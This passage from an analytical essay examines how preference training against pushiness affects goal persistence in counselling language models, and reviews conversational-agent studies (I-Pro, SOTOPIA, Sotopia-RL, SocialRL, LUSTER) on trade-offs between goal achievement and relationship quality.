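Persistence falls at every step, and attunement rises at every step but the first. The individual steps are too small to distinguish from variation between seeds, since the three seeds at $\lambda = 1$ range from 0.380 to 0.426. The overall trend is credible, and it is what we would expect if stronger training against pushiness did more harm to persistence.

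Chen and colleagues conclude that training needs a signal against both failures, but the middle row casts some doubt on this remedy. At $\lambda = 0.5$, half of the pairs penalise capitulation and half penalise confrontation, yet persistence still fell. Their own explanation would be that these models seldom capitulate, so the pairs penalising capitulation had little to correct. If so, the signal has to penalise failures of persistence that the models actually make, and adding capitulating replies to the rejected pool is not enough.

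They also varied $\beta$, which controls how strongly DPO holds the model near its starting point. They report that lowering $\beta$ makes the trade-off steadily worse, with the GP win-rate falling from 0.40 at $\beta = 0.5$ to 0.38 at 0.3 and 0.26 at 0.05. However, the 0.40 is an average over three seeds, while the other two figures come from a single seed. With that seed, GP is 0.380 and RA is 0.606 at both $\beta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The evidence for a $\beta$ effect is therefore one run at 0.05, where GP dropped to 0.261 and RA rose to 0.729. That change is large and unlikely to be noise, but one run doesn't establish a gradual relationship.

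Changing the judge that labelled the training data for confrontation made little difference to the result. Chen and colleagues had a judge from another model family relabel the data for Qwen3-8B, rebuilt the pairs, and trained again with three seeds. GP was 0.410 and RA was 0.584. The final comparisons still used the same one-line question about keeping the goal alive, so this check can't rule out that judges in general give some credit for forcefulness.

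### Why the penalty could spread to the goal

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of persistence to an entanglement between confrontation and goal pursuit. The phrases that push a client are often the ones that keep the conversation on the subject of change, so training the model to push less also makes it raise the subject less.

Suppose a base model argues with the client in 40 of every 100 replies and responds gently in the other 60. It asks "Have you thought about what this does to your health?" in 32 of the arguing replies and 30 of the gentle ones. A developer who objects only to the arguing builds training pairs from this output, with a gentle reply preferred and an arguing reply rejected. The question then appears in 80% of the rejected replies and 50% of the preferred ones.

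*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses DPO with a simplified model that suits this case. Every feature of a reply has a weight, and a reply's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total weight. Training can lower the loss by changing the weight of any feature that helps to predict the winner, whether or not anyone cared about that feature. The first update changes the weights in proportion to the average difference between preferred and rejected replies:

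$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(y_w) - \phi(y_l)\big] = \begin{pmatrix} 0 - 1 \\ 0.5 - 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of a reply, with arguing in the top row and the health question in the bottom row, and $\theta$ holds their weights. The question loses 30% as much weight as arguing does, though the developer never objected to the question. For simplicity, we assume that this ratio holds until arguing is ten times less likely, compared with an otherwise identical reply that doesn't argue. The question is then about half as likely, since $10^{-0.3} \approx 0.5$. The table shows the resulting percentages of replies and what they would have been if only the weight of arguing had changed.

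| | Before | Only arguing loses weight | The question loses weight too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues and asks the question | 32 | 5 | 3 |
| Argues without asking it | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Gentle and asks the question | 30 | 47 | 32 |
| Gentle without asking it | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| **All replies that ask it** | 62 | 52 | 35 |

Some loss is unavoidable in this example, because arguing replies included the question more often and there are now fewer of them. The rest occurs because the penalty also affected gentle replies, which used to include the question half the time and now include it a third of the time. Chen and colleagues report something similar in their trained models, which sometimes replace a warranted caution with agreement, even where the base model had handled the client well.

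In this example, if the preferred replies asked the question as often as the rejected ones, the second entry in the equation would be zero, and the first update would not change how often the model asks the question. An experimenter could test this by matching the preferred and rejected replies on how specifically they refer to the client's goal. If persistence still fell, something other than the choice of pairs would be linking pushing to pursuing the goal.

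### Two other mechanisms

The preferred replies may simply have been less persistent than the rejected ones. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, studied DPO on data where each reply also has a score on some separate criterion, such as correctness or length. They call a pair a conflict pair if the preferred reply has the worse score on that criterion. Conflict pairs push the criterion down during training, and the remaining pairs pull it back up. To predict which side will win, they compute a ratio from the data before training begins:

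$$\rho^*_{\mathrm{eq}} = \frac{(1 - p_c)\;\overline{|\Delta c|}_{\mathrm{match}}}{p_c\;\overline{\Delta c}_{\mathrm{conf}}}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of conflict pairs, and the cost $c$ rises as the score on the criterion falls. $\Delta c$ is the preferred reply's cost minus the rejected reply's. The denominator averages $\Delta c$ over conflict pairs, and the numerator averages its absolute value over the remaining pairs. A ratio below 1 predicts that the score on the criterion will fall. Liu and Yan tested the ratio on six datasets, and it correctly separated the five where the score fell from the one where it held steady.

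Goal persistence can serve as the second criterion, with $3 - \text{GP}$ as the cost. In the counselling data, preferred replies and rejected confrontations both have a GP of 2 or 3. A conflict pair occurs when a gentle reflection that scores 2 is preferred to a lecture that scores 3. There were probably many such pairs, because the model that wrote the preferred replies had instructions to use "at most" one gentle question or double-sided reflection and not to force one into every reply. A reply without either scores 2. The model that wrote the confrontations had instructions to stay on the goal.

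The result at $\lambda = 0.5$ fits this account poorly. In half of the pairs, the rejected reply is a capitulation, which scores 0 or 1, so the preferred reply scores at least one point higher. In the other half, the preferred reply scores at most one point lower. The ratio must therefore be at least 1, and the formula predicts that persistence will hold. But the measured GP win-rate was 0.423, a drop at the edge of statistical significance.

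The formula assumes that a point of difference has about the same effect in every pair, which may be false. If the model learns little from rejecting a reply it would hardly ever produce, the capitulation pairs would not make up for the confrontation pairs. The scale is also coarse, so two replies that both score 3 count as equal even where a judge comparing them side by side would find the lecture more persistent. Asking a judge the GP comparison question about each training pair would show how many pairs favour the less persistent reply. Chen and colleagues have released the pairs, so this check needs no new training.

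Developers' remedy depends on why persistence weakens. If the training pairs are unbalanced, better pairs would remove most of the loss. But if ordinary ways of raising a difficult subject are inherently a little pushy, some loss would remain even with carefully balanced pairs.

Training against pushiness could also weaken persistence when the pairs are balanced. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply only relative to the rejected one, so both can become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this tends to happen when the model represents the two replies similarly, and that the lost probability can go to replies with the opposite meaning. In one of their tests, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, and its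 refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

A gentle reply about a client's drinking has much in common with a lecture about it, so training against the lecture could make both less likely and make replies unlike either more likely, including those that don't address the drinking. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) attributes this joint movement to the form of the loss, which makes the change in each reply's probability depend on the other's gradient. It calls this gradient entanglement. Despite the similar name, this property of the training objective is distinct from what Chen and colleagues describe, which is two behaviours sharing the same phrases. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still lists gradient entanglement among the difficulties of DPO.

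Anyone with the trained models could check for displacement by measuring whether training made the preferred replies less probable. Razin and colleagues largely eliminated the loss of refusals by removing the training pairs whose two replies the model represented most similarly, and the same filtering could serve as another test.

### Attunement without the training

Chen and colleagues argue that the training weakens persistence, not attunement itself. Their main evidence comes from the untrained Qwen3-8B with one sentence added to its prompt, telling it not to argue. Its RA win-rate was 0.81, well above the 0.61 that training achieved, and its GP win-rate was 0.45.

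That 0.45 is not significantly below parity, but its interval runs from 0.37 to 0.53, so the data are compatible with a moderate loss of persistence, including one as large as the trained model's. The difference between 0.45 and the trained model's 0.40 is about as big as its standard error, so comparing the two directly doesn't show that the instruction reduced persistence any less than training did.

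A comparison that Chen and colleagues do not emphasise supports their case better. The run at $\beta = 0.05$ reached an RA of 0.73, closer to the instructed model's, and a GP of 0.26. The instructed model was more attuned and far more persistent, by about three standard errors. At a high level of attunement, then, this kind of training reduced persistence much more than an instruction did.

The instruction called for both direction and attunement, while the confrontation pairs penalised only a lack of attunement. The experiment therefore shows that Qwen3-8B can become much more attuned without losing much direction. It leaves open whether the loss of direction in training came from changing the model's weights or from targeting only attunement. Testing an instruction to stop arguing that did not mention direction would help to separate these explanations, as would training on pairs that select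 for persistence as strongly as for attunement.

### Imitation lowered persistence too

Supervised fine-tuning is the control that fits the entanglement explanation worst. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the preferred replies, without using any rejected replies. Its GP win-rate fell to 0.35 (interval 0.28 to 0.43), so persistence dropped at least as far as it did under the penalty on confrontation. Attunement did not measurably improve, with an RA win-rate of 0.52, close to parity.

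They write that imitation "does not reproduce the trade-off", which is true in the sense that nothing rose in exchange for the lost persistence. But imitation still weakened persistence without any penalty on confrontation, and that loss was the part of the trade-off that appeared on every base model. Penalising pushiness is therefore not the only way to weaken a model's persistence.

The model may have been imitating replies that were less persistent than its own. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.92 for GP on the test clients before training. The counsellors in AnnoMI's good sessions averaged 1.66 when answering sustain talk, and although the selection removed replies that scored below 2, many of the remaining replies probably scored exactly 2. *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI* also reports that these counsellors most often answered sustain talk with a reflection. An accurate reflection can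 be excellent counselling without mentioning the next step. If this is the cause, the imitation result is better evidence about the examples than about fine-tuning.

The same examples could have contributed to the DPO result, since they are the preferred replies there too. The capitulation run on Qwen3-8B is evidence against this, because it used the same pool and its GP stayed at 0.518. However, every rejected reply in that run neglected the goal, so the pairs also trained the model toward persistence, which might have cancelled an opposite effect from the examples. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives another reason to expect the two methods to differ, because the rejected reply can dominate a DPO update and the model may therefore learn more about what to avoid than about what to copy. A run that paired the preferred replies with the base model's own good replies would show the effect of the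 examples alone.

### Why the capitulation training did so little

After training against capitulation, Qwen3-8B scored near parity on both measures, with a GP of 0.52 and an RA of 0.53. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.47 and 0.46, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.43 and 0.51. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training had nothing to correct because these models rarely capitulate, and that a penalty's possible effects on a model depend on the model's existing failures.

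The experiment was too small to support that conclusion for two of the three models. The researchers drew on the models' own capitulations and found few, so the capitulation set for Qwen2.5-7B had 20 pairs and the one for Llama-3.1-8B had 47. With three passes through the data in batches of 16, Qwen2.5-7B received about six updates from its capitulation set, compared with about 130 from its confrontation set of 700 pairs. More than 60% of the comparisons in the two capitulation runs were ties, as one would expect if the models had barely changed. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat these runs as well-powered null results.

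Qwen3-8B had 499 pairs, so its result is stronger evidence, but the comparison could still have missed a small benefit. The model confronts about four times as often as it capitulates. If a penalty's effect were proportional to how often the model commits the fault, removing capitulation would raise GP by about a quarter as much as removing confrontation lowered it, to roughly 0.525. The measured value of 0.518, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.60, is consistent with both that increase and no effect.

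The evaluation may also have hidden some of the benefit. Chen and colleagues measured the failure rates on randomly sampled replies, but for the test they had each model give its single most probable reply, choosing the most likely word at every step. The untrained Qwen3-8B rolled with resistance 85% of the time in the test, compared with 52% in the samples. Training could have made capitulation rarer among the sampled replies without changing the most probable one.

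Nor was the loss of persistence proportional to how often a model was confrontational. Qwen2.5-7B confronts in 60% of its replies and Llama-3.1-8B in 24%, yet they lost almost the same amount of persistence. How often a model fails may determine whether a developer can find enough examples to train on, but it does not predict how much persistence the model will lose in training.

Chen and colleagues support their account with an earlier attempt that used only scripted failures. The model learned to rank the training pairs correctly almost 80% of the time, but its own replies did not change, with GP at 0.48 for both kinds of penalty. They infer that the model can learn to behave differently only from its own failures. Sun (2026) offers some independent support in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*. Adding a penalty on the reply that the untrained model would have given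 improved results on a general chat benchmark, which suggests that a fixed set of pairs misses something useful.

However, the attempt with scripted failures differed from the later runs in its training settings as well as in the source of the replies. Its scores match those of a pilot that made one pass through the data instead of three, at half the learning rate, and Chen and colleagues elsewhere attribute that pilot's lack of effect to too small an update. Either the scripted replies or too small an update could explain the attempt's scores. Training on scripted failures at the later settings would show which.

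### Other models and later work

The "rarely capitulate" finding may not hold for other models or other conversations. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) tested models on three short scripted conversations in which a distressed user asks for something they hope will win them respect: a designer bag, a famous partner, or weight-loss drugs and cosmetic surgery. GPT 5.4 helped with the request or endorsed its value as a status symbol in 91% of sessions and Grok 4.1 in 99%, usually after telling the user that it would not solve the problem. Claude 4.6 never did either. The 900 sessions repeat only three scripts, and the models had no counselling goal to abandon, so these rates aren't comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. They do show that models differ greatly in how readily they give way, and a penalty on capitulation would have far more to correct in a model that often does.

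Chen and colleagues published their experiment in July 2026, and as of early December nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply. In the nearest later work, *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated smokers from the transcripts of 83 real ones to test counsellors. A simulated client becomes willing to discuss next steps only after the counsellor has drawn out both sides of their ambivalence and strengthened their reasons for change, and breaks off if the counsellor keeps asking for a commitment too early. Counsellors should therefore fail if they either push or let the subject drop. The study compared counsellors with different prompts and control signals, not different training, but researchers could use the same clients to test a model before and after training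 that penalises confrontation.

The original experiment would be quick and inexpensive to replicate, since each training run took less than an hour on a single GPU and the judging and scripted replies cost about eight dollars in total. A replication with larger models or more data would be more useful. The three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, and the main sets held fewer than a thousand pairs each. A larger model might better distinguish a gentle question from a pushy one and so lose less persistence. More pairs could teach a small model the same distinction, or they could push it further toward the result of the $\beta = 0.05$ run, which had the highest attunement and the lowest persistence.

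## The case that the two aims conflict in the conversation itself

Better training data might have prevented some of the loss of persistence in the counselling models that Chen and colleagues trained. On the second view, no training could have prevented all of it, because the model can send only one reply each turn, and the reply that best advances the goal is often not the one the user would most like. If a client is angry about a row at home, for example, the model can't spend the same turn on both the row and the client's drinking. A human counsellor or a hand-written program would face the same conflict, so the argument does not depend on any claim about fine-tuning.

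### Choosing the next topic

An early version of the argument comes from *Interacting with Non-Cooperative User* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes an agent that has to lead a chat about films from a starting topic to a goal topic, for example from the actor Andy Lau to the film *Raging Fire*. The agent moves through a network of 7,477 linked topics and can introduce only a topic directly linked to the last one mentioned. Tactful wording can't help it, because the agent only names topics, and a simulated user replies only with one or more topics and a number for how much it likes each.

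The simulated user has a fixed preference for every topic, which the program derives from randomly drawn tastes. Its satisfaction is the average of its preferences for the topics covered so far. While satisfaction is above a threshold, the user stays on the agent's topic. Below that threshold, it brings up topics it likes better, which may lead away from the goal. Below a second, lower threshold, it leaves the conversation. A tolerance setting moves both thresholds. Users with a tolerance of 0.8 stop cooperating when satisfaction falls to about 0.63, while those with a tolerance of 1.2 stop at about 0.42.

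The agent's policy, I-Pro, gives each available topic a score:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{closeness rank} + (1 - w) \times \text{preference rank}$$

The goal weight $w$ sets how much closeness to the goal counts relative to the user's preference. Higher ranks are better, and I-Pro introduces the topic with the highest score. In an example from Lei and colleagues, the user has left the path, and the agent can bring up either the actress Jacklyn Wu, who is closer to the goal, or the film *Almost a Love Story*, which the user would probably prefer. If these are the only two options, the choice depends on $w$.

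| Topic | Closeness rank | Preference rank | Score if $w = 0.7$ | Score if $w = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacklyn Wu | 2 | 1 | **1.7** | 1.3 |
| *Almost a Love Story* | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | **1.7** |

No value of $w$ gives the user the preferred topic and also takes the shortest path.

I-Pro recalculates the weight at every turn. A small network computes it from four inputs:

- the number of turns so far;
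- the distance from the current topic to the goal;
- an estimate of the user's satisfaction;
- the record of when the user has cooperated and when not.

Lei and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, using a reward with five terms. The policy receives 100 times any change in user satisfaction, plus a term for progress toward the goal that shrinks slightly as the conversation goes on. It gains 20 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 if the user leaves, and loses 10 if it fails to reach the goal within 20 turns. A rise of 0.2 in satisfaction therefore adds as much reward as reaching the goal. Lei and colleagues chose these weights, and a different choice would have produced a different compromise between satisfaction and reaching the goal.

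The study compared I-Pro with simple rules on a mix of tolerant and intolerant users. The goal score gives slightly less credit for a success the longer it takes to achieve.

| Policy | Goal completion (%) | User satisfaction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the topic closest to the goal | 57.0 | 53.5 |
| I-Pro | 29.7 | 59.3 |
| Always the user's favourite topic | 1.2 | 62.1 |
| A random topic | 1.3 | 52.9 |

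I-Pro falls between the two extremes, as this view predicts, though it does somewhat better than a simple mixture of them. A developer who used the closest-topic rule in 51% of conversations and the favourite-topic rule in the rest would match I-Pro's goal completion with a satisfaction of 57.7, about a point and a half lower than I-Pro's. This advantage may be partly an artefact, because Lei and colleagues ran each policy 100 times and averaged only the runs that no other run had beaten on both scores. That method makes a policy look better if its results vary widely, as I-Pro's did.

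The learned weight changed with the user's tolerance. With a tolerance of 1.2, the weight averaged 0.50, and I-Pro scored 34.5 for goal completion and 57.3 for satisfaction. With a tolerance of 0.8, the weight fell to 0.45 and goal completion to 22.5, while satisfaction rose to 61.9. The weight also rose during a conversation, in one example from 0.07 at the second turn to 0.55 at the fifteenth. The policy learned to please the user first and steer later, although the reward did not prescribe that order.

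Other results suggest that the two aims conflict less over a whole conversation than in a single turn, partly because pleasing the user helps the agent reach its goal. When Lei and colleagues removed the inputs for satisfaction and cooperation, both scores fell, because the agent could no longer detect displeasure and caused more detours. An agent using the closest-topic rule also completed fewer goals with intolerant users (48.2%) than with tolerant ones (63.6%).

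The experiment's design made a conflict almost inevitable, because the user's preferences are unrelated to the agent's goal and each turn can cover only one topic. A counselling client has usually come to discuss what the counsellor wants to discuss, and a reply in words can serve both aims at once, as SAMHSA's double-sided reflection does. I-Pro shows what happens when an agent has to choose between the two aims, but it doesn't show how often a language model faces that choice.

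### Separate scores for goals and relationships

Later work tests the conflict in full conversations. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built an environment in which two characters with private goals talk for up to 20 turns. Language models or people play the characters. In one scenario, a seller asks $100 for an antique chair but aims for $90, while the buyer aims for $80.

A judge then scores each character on seven dimensions. The goal score, from 0 to 10, measures how fully the character got what they wanted. The relationship score, from -5 to 5, measures whether the conversation damaged or improved the characters' relationship, including any effect on reputation. The relationship score is only a rough stand-in for responsiveness, because a buyer who pays the full $100 may improve the relationship without having responded to anything the seller said.

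Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and checked its scores against human ratings. For characters played by models, the two correlated at 0.71 on goals and 0.56 on relationships. When they disagreed, GPT-4's score was more often the higher one.

SOTOPIA compared GPT-4 with human players three years ago, and its results are a problem for a strict version of the view that the two aims conflict. On 20 difficult tasks, GPT-4 averaged 4.85 for goals when talking with people, while people talking with each other averaged 6.15. The relationship scores were almost the same, at 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.80 for people. GPT-4 kept restating what its partner had said before answering, and it offered compromises where people held out, for example over which music to play. This extra attentiveness did not lead to a better relationship. However, the comparison used only 60 conversations, so it could have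 missed a modest difference in relationships.

Many later studies would not reveal a trade-off even if one occurred. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), for example, focuses on the goal score and the average of all seven dimensions. A one-point drop in the relationship score lowers that average by only 0.14, so a small gain elsewhere would hide it.

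### Sotopia-RL and a gain on both scores

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, trained a model with a reward for relationships as well as goals. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and rates how much each utterance contributed to the final scores for goal, relationship and knowledge (learning something new). An utterance's reward on each dimension is the final score multiplied by its contribution. The method rescales the three rewards to a common range and averages them with equal weight.

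GPT-4o rates the utterances with hindsight, which isn't available mid-conversation, so a second model learns to predict the reward from the conversation so far. Qwen2.5-7B, already trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, then trains on those predictions one reply at a time.

In Yu and colleagues' own tests, the two scores rose together. On 14 hard scenarios, the goal score went from 6.76 after imitation training to 7.81, and the relationship score from 2.49 to 3.41. Rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score to 7.24, about as much as rewarding only the goal did (7.21). If friendliness used up turns needed to reach the goal, rewarding friendliness alone should have lowered the goal score.

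The size of these gains is uncertain. When GPT-4o did the scoring, the goal score was 0.97 points higher than with an earlier training method, but when humans did it, the difference was only 0.48. Doubling the weight on relationships lowered the relationship score from 3.41 to 3.00, an odd result which suggests that scores vary a good deal between training runs. On the full set of 90 scenarios, the score for keeping secrets, where 0 is perfect, fell from -0.09 to -0.61, so goal and relationship scores can improve together partly at the expense of secrecy.

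### The reverse trade-off

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) retrained Qwen2.5-7B with Sotopia-RL and compared the result with a new method, also called SocialRL. The main test uses 259 scenarios from a related collection and stricter scoring, which counts a goal as achieved only if the judge can quote the other character agreeing to it. The relationship score is the change in how favourably the other character regards the speaker, from -1 to 1, multiplied by 100 in the tables here. Each cell gives the goal score, then the relationship score.

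| Conversation partner | Before training | Sotopia-RL | SocialRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5 / 23.5 | 41.2 / 26.0 | 43.3 / 28.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4 / 22.8 | 43.7 / 20.9 | 45.8 / 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 44.6 / 32.1 | 49.0 / 17.8 | 56.7 / 36.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 / 45.8 | 60.5 / 39.4 | 63.3 / 51.6 |

Sotopia-RL raised goal achievement with every partner but lowered the relationship score with three of the four, even though a third of the reward in Yu and colleagues' design is for the relationship. The relationship score fell most with Qwen3.5-35B, by almost half. Plain imitation of GPT-4o's conversations had a similar effect with the same partner (49.9 and 22.3), so the loss is not peculiar to Sotopia-RL. The counselling models changed in the opposite direction, becoming gentler and less persistent.

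Both scores rose with only one partner, Qwen2.5-7B, which was also the model used in training. Yu and colleagues' main tests also used a partner built on that model, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. The results also depend on the scenarios. On SOTOPIA's original 90 scenarios, Wang and colleagues' version of Sotopia-RL improved both scores on average.

### How SocialRL improved both

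SocialRL scores each turn on six qualities.

| Reward | What the judge model looks for |
|---|---|
| Goal advancement | Movement toward the speaker's own goal |
| Strategic positioning | A suitable tactic, such as holding firm, softening or making an offer |
| Relational attunement | Tact with the other person's emotions and dignity |
| Persona consistency | A fit with the character's values and way of speaking |
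| Contextual coherence | A natural connection to what came before |
| Turn quality | A concise, natural turn that neither stalls nor closes too soon |

"Relational attunement" here means Wang and colleagues' own measure, not the counselling scale of the same name. For each quality, the judge model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria suited to that point in the conversation, and the score is the share of those criteria that the reply passes.

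The judge model also sets the weight of each quality at each turn. Coherence, character and rapport count more early in a conversation, and the goal and tactics count more in the middle. Near the end, the weights balance settling the matter with preserving the relationship. The judge infers the stage from the conversation instead of counting turns. Wang and colleagues built this shift into the reward, whereas I-Pro learned a similar one, from pleasing the user to steering the conversation.

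The weighted average of the six scores is the process reward $P_t$. The total reward for turn $t$ is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} 0.3\,P_t & \text{before the final turn} \\ 0.3\,P_t + O & \text{at the final turn} \end{cases}$$

where $O$ scores the outcome of the whole conversation. A turn with a process score of 0.8 earns 0.24, and the same turn at the end of a conversation with an outcome score of 1 earns 1.24.

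SocialRL trains on whole conversations because the value of a reply may appear only later. A friendly opening that doesn't advance the goal right away might make the other person willing to agree six turns later. Each turn gets credit for later rewards as well as its own, reduced by 5% for every turn of delay. An outcome reward of 1 adds about 0.63 to the credit of a turn nine turns before the end.

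A second network, the value network, predicts how much reward to expect from the current point in the conversation. Training makes a reply more likely when the conversation goes better than predicted. The prediction is needed because the expected reward at the sixth turn of a friendly chat is very different from that at the sixth turn of a quarrel. If training compared every reply with the average conversation instead, a skilful reply in the middle of a quarrel would look like a failure.

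One pair of conversations shows the intended effect. Ethan, played by Qwen2.5-7B, has to get his friend Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. Before training, Ethan replies, "Sure, take your time," and leaves Benjamin to set his own limit. After training, Ethan proposes a timer, they settle on ninety seconds, and Benjamin later asks for a nudge if he slows down again. The judge gave both conversations the same relationship score but counted the goal as achieved only in the second. However, Ethan had an easier start in the second conversation, because Benjamin had just invited him to call a timer.

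The result with Qwen3.5-35B probably overstates SocialRL's advantage. Wang and colleagues used a model of that name and size to score the turns during training, so SocialRL may have learned to write turns that this model scores highly. SocialRL's lead over Sotopia-RL in goal achievement was 7.7 points with this partner and between 2 and 3 points with each of the others. Both scores still rose with every partner, so the improvement doesn't depend on Qwen3.5-35B.

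### Which components did the work

Wang and colleagues trained further versions of Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method removed or replaced, and tested them with GPT-5.5 as the partner.

| Version | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5 | 45.8 |
| Full SocialRL | 63.3 | 51.6 |
| Outcome reward only, no turn-level rewards | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Group average in place of the value network | 53.4 | 43.6 |
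| No reward for goal advancement | 55.3 | 48.6 |
| No reward for strategic positioning | 56.1 | 47.9 |
| No reward for relational attunement | 61.8 | 40.1 |
| Equal weights throughout | 58.7 | 47.2 |
| Best constant weights | 60.9 | 46.8 |
| Preset weights for each stage | 60.4 | 48.7 |

The improvement came from combining whole-conversation training, turn-level rewards and the value network. Training on whole conversations achieved almost nothing without the turn-level rewards. Without the value network, those rewards did little for the goal, and the relationship score fell.

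Without the reward for relational attunement, goal achievement still rose by about nine points, but the relationship score fell nearly six points below its starting value. This is the clearest demonstration of the reverse trade-off, because only one part of the reward differs from the full method. Training against pushiness had a similar result, lowering the quality it did not reward.

Removing either of the goal rewards lowered the model's relationship score from 51.6 to 48.6 or 47.9, depending on which one was removed. If the goal and the relationship competed at every turn, the score should have risen. Some of what makes a speaker effective, such as making a concrete offer at the right time, apparently also makes them easier to deal with.

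The case for shifting the weights by stage is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. Their preset schedule, which they group with the "fixed" alternatives, does shift by stage, from mostly rapport to mostly the goal. It did about as well as the best constant weights, scoring half a point lower on goals and two points higher on relationships. The larger gain came from having the judge model set the weights for each turn, which favours fitting the balance to the situation over following a standard order. The differences are only a few points, and Wang and colleagues report repeating only the evaluation, so variation between training runs could account for some of the differences.

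### What a gain on both scores shows

A model that improves on both scores was not on the Pareto frontier before the improvement, so the improvement doesn't show whether a frontier exists. SocialRL did not reach one, because GPT-5.5 scored well above it in the same role with Qwen3.5-35B as its partner (75.3 versus 56.7 for goals, and 40.1 versus 36.3 for relationships).

The same caution applies to evidence for a trade-off. Chen and colleagues varied their penalty on confrontation and describe the results as a frontier with "no free point". That frontier shows the limits of one training method rather than of conversation, because the untrained model, when instructed not to argue, scored higher on both persistence and attunement than any run in which confrontations made up at least half of the rejected replies.

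Better evidence for the conflict view comes from comparing easier and harder scenarios. With GPT-5.5 as the partner on SOTOPIA's full set of 90, SocialRL improved both scores for three of the four models that Wang and colleagues trained. On the 14 hard scenarios, where interests conflict more sharply and intentions are less obvious, it improved both for only one.

| Model, on the hard scenarios | Goal, before and after | Relationship, before and after |
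|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.18 → 5.54 | 2.49 → 2.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.58 → 5.94 | -0.07 → 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.71 → 6.77 | 1.99 → 2.38 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.05 → 6.22 | -0.12 → 0.39 |

Qwen2.5-7B started with the highest relationship score and the lowest goal score, and training raised its goal score but lowered its relationship score. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B started with good goal scores and poor relationship scores, and training had the opposite effect. A shared reward that moves every model toward a similar balance would produce this pattern. There were only fourteen scenarios, and three of the four models still had room to improve on both scores after training, since GPT-5.5 did better on both in their place (6.95 and 2.28). The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose relationship score was slightly higher than GPT-5.5's. Still, gains on both scores were harder to achieve where the characters'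 interests clashed.

In the case of the antique chair, for example, no price satisfies both a buyer who wants to pay $80 and a seller who wants $90, so one of them has to be disappointed, however politely the other bargains. The conflict view is strongest in cases like this, where the goal requires the other person to give something up, and weaker in counselling, where the client has chosen the goal.

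### The limits of simulated partners

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conversations between models, rated by another model. The ratings appear sound. When three people rated 100 of Wang and colleagues' conversations, their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. But this agreement doesn't show that a real person would have reacted as the simulated partner did.

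Simulated partners may be too easy to win over. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that success with a compliant user can be weak evidence of an agent's skill. Their method trains the simulated user alongside the agent and rewards the user for resisting the agent's goal and for behaving rationally. The trained 4-billion-parameter agent then bargained over prices with soft and hard test users. It succeeded in 68.9% of conversations with soft users and 62.1% with hard users. Under a stricter measure that also takes the user's rationality into account, the rates fell to 7.3% and 25.9%.

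Users who give in too readily let an agent reach its goal without causing ill feeling, which would make the conflict look smaller than it is. Lei and colleagues drew their users' tastes at random, which makes the conflict look larger than it is. Making users harder may not correct for their giving in too readily. In Liu and colleagues' emotional-support test, the same agent succeeded slightly more often with hard users (100%) than with soft ones (99%).

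Experiments with real people are feasible. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) reports that a model trained to negotiate prices kept its improvements in a live test with customers. A direct test of the conflict view would sample many replies from a strong model at a single point in a conversation. Experts would rank the replies by how well they advance the goal, and people in the user's position would rank them by how well they respond to what the user has said. If the same reply usually came first in both rankings, the model would seldom have to choose between the two aims.

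## The case that both aims improve when both are rewarded

On the third view, a model loses persistence because its reward doesn't include it, and a developer can prevent the loss by rewarding persistence too. Responsiveness and persistence may still conflict in some replies, but this view holds that most models are far enough from the best available compromise that training can improve both. Chen and colleagues did not test this directly, because they trained on pairs of replies without a separate reward for each aim.

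Ordinary preference data can easily leave out an aim. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that a single comparison combines many reasons into one verdict. If a rater prefers a gentle question to a lecture, the data don't show whether the lecture lost because of its tone or because it raised the subject at all, while separate rewards for each aim keep that information.

### A booking assistant with two rewards

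Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*. Their assistant, LUSTER, answers enquiries and makes bookings for trains, hotels, restaurants and other services. They trained versions of it with a reward for the user's emotion, a reward for completing the task, both, or neither.

Before each reply, LUSTER labels the user's emotion, records what the user has asked for, looks up matching entries in a database, chooses an action such as asking for the departure time, and picks a tone such as apologetic or enthusiastic. It first learns to imitate about 8,400 human conversations and then trains with a simulated user.

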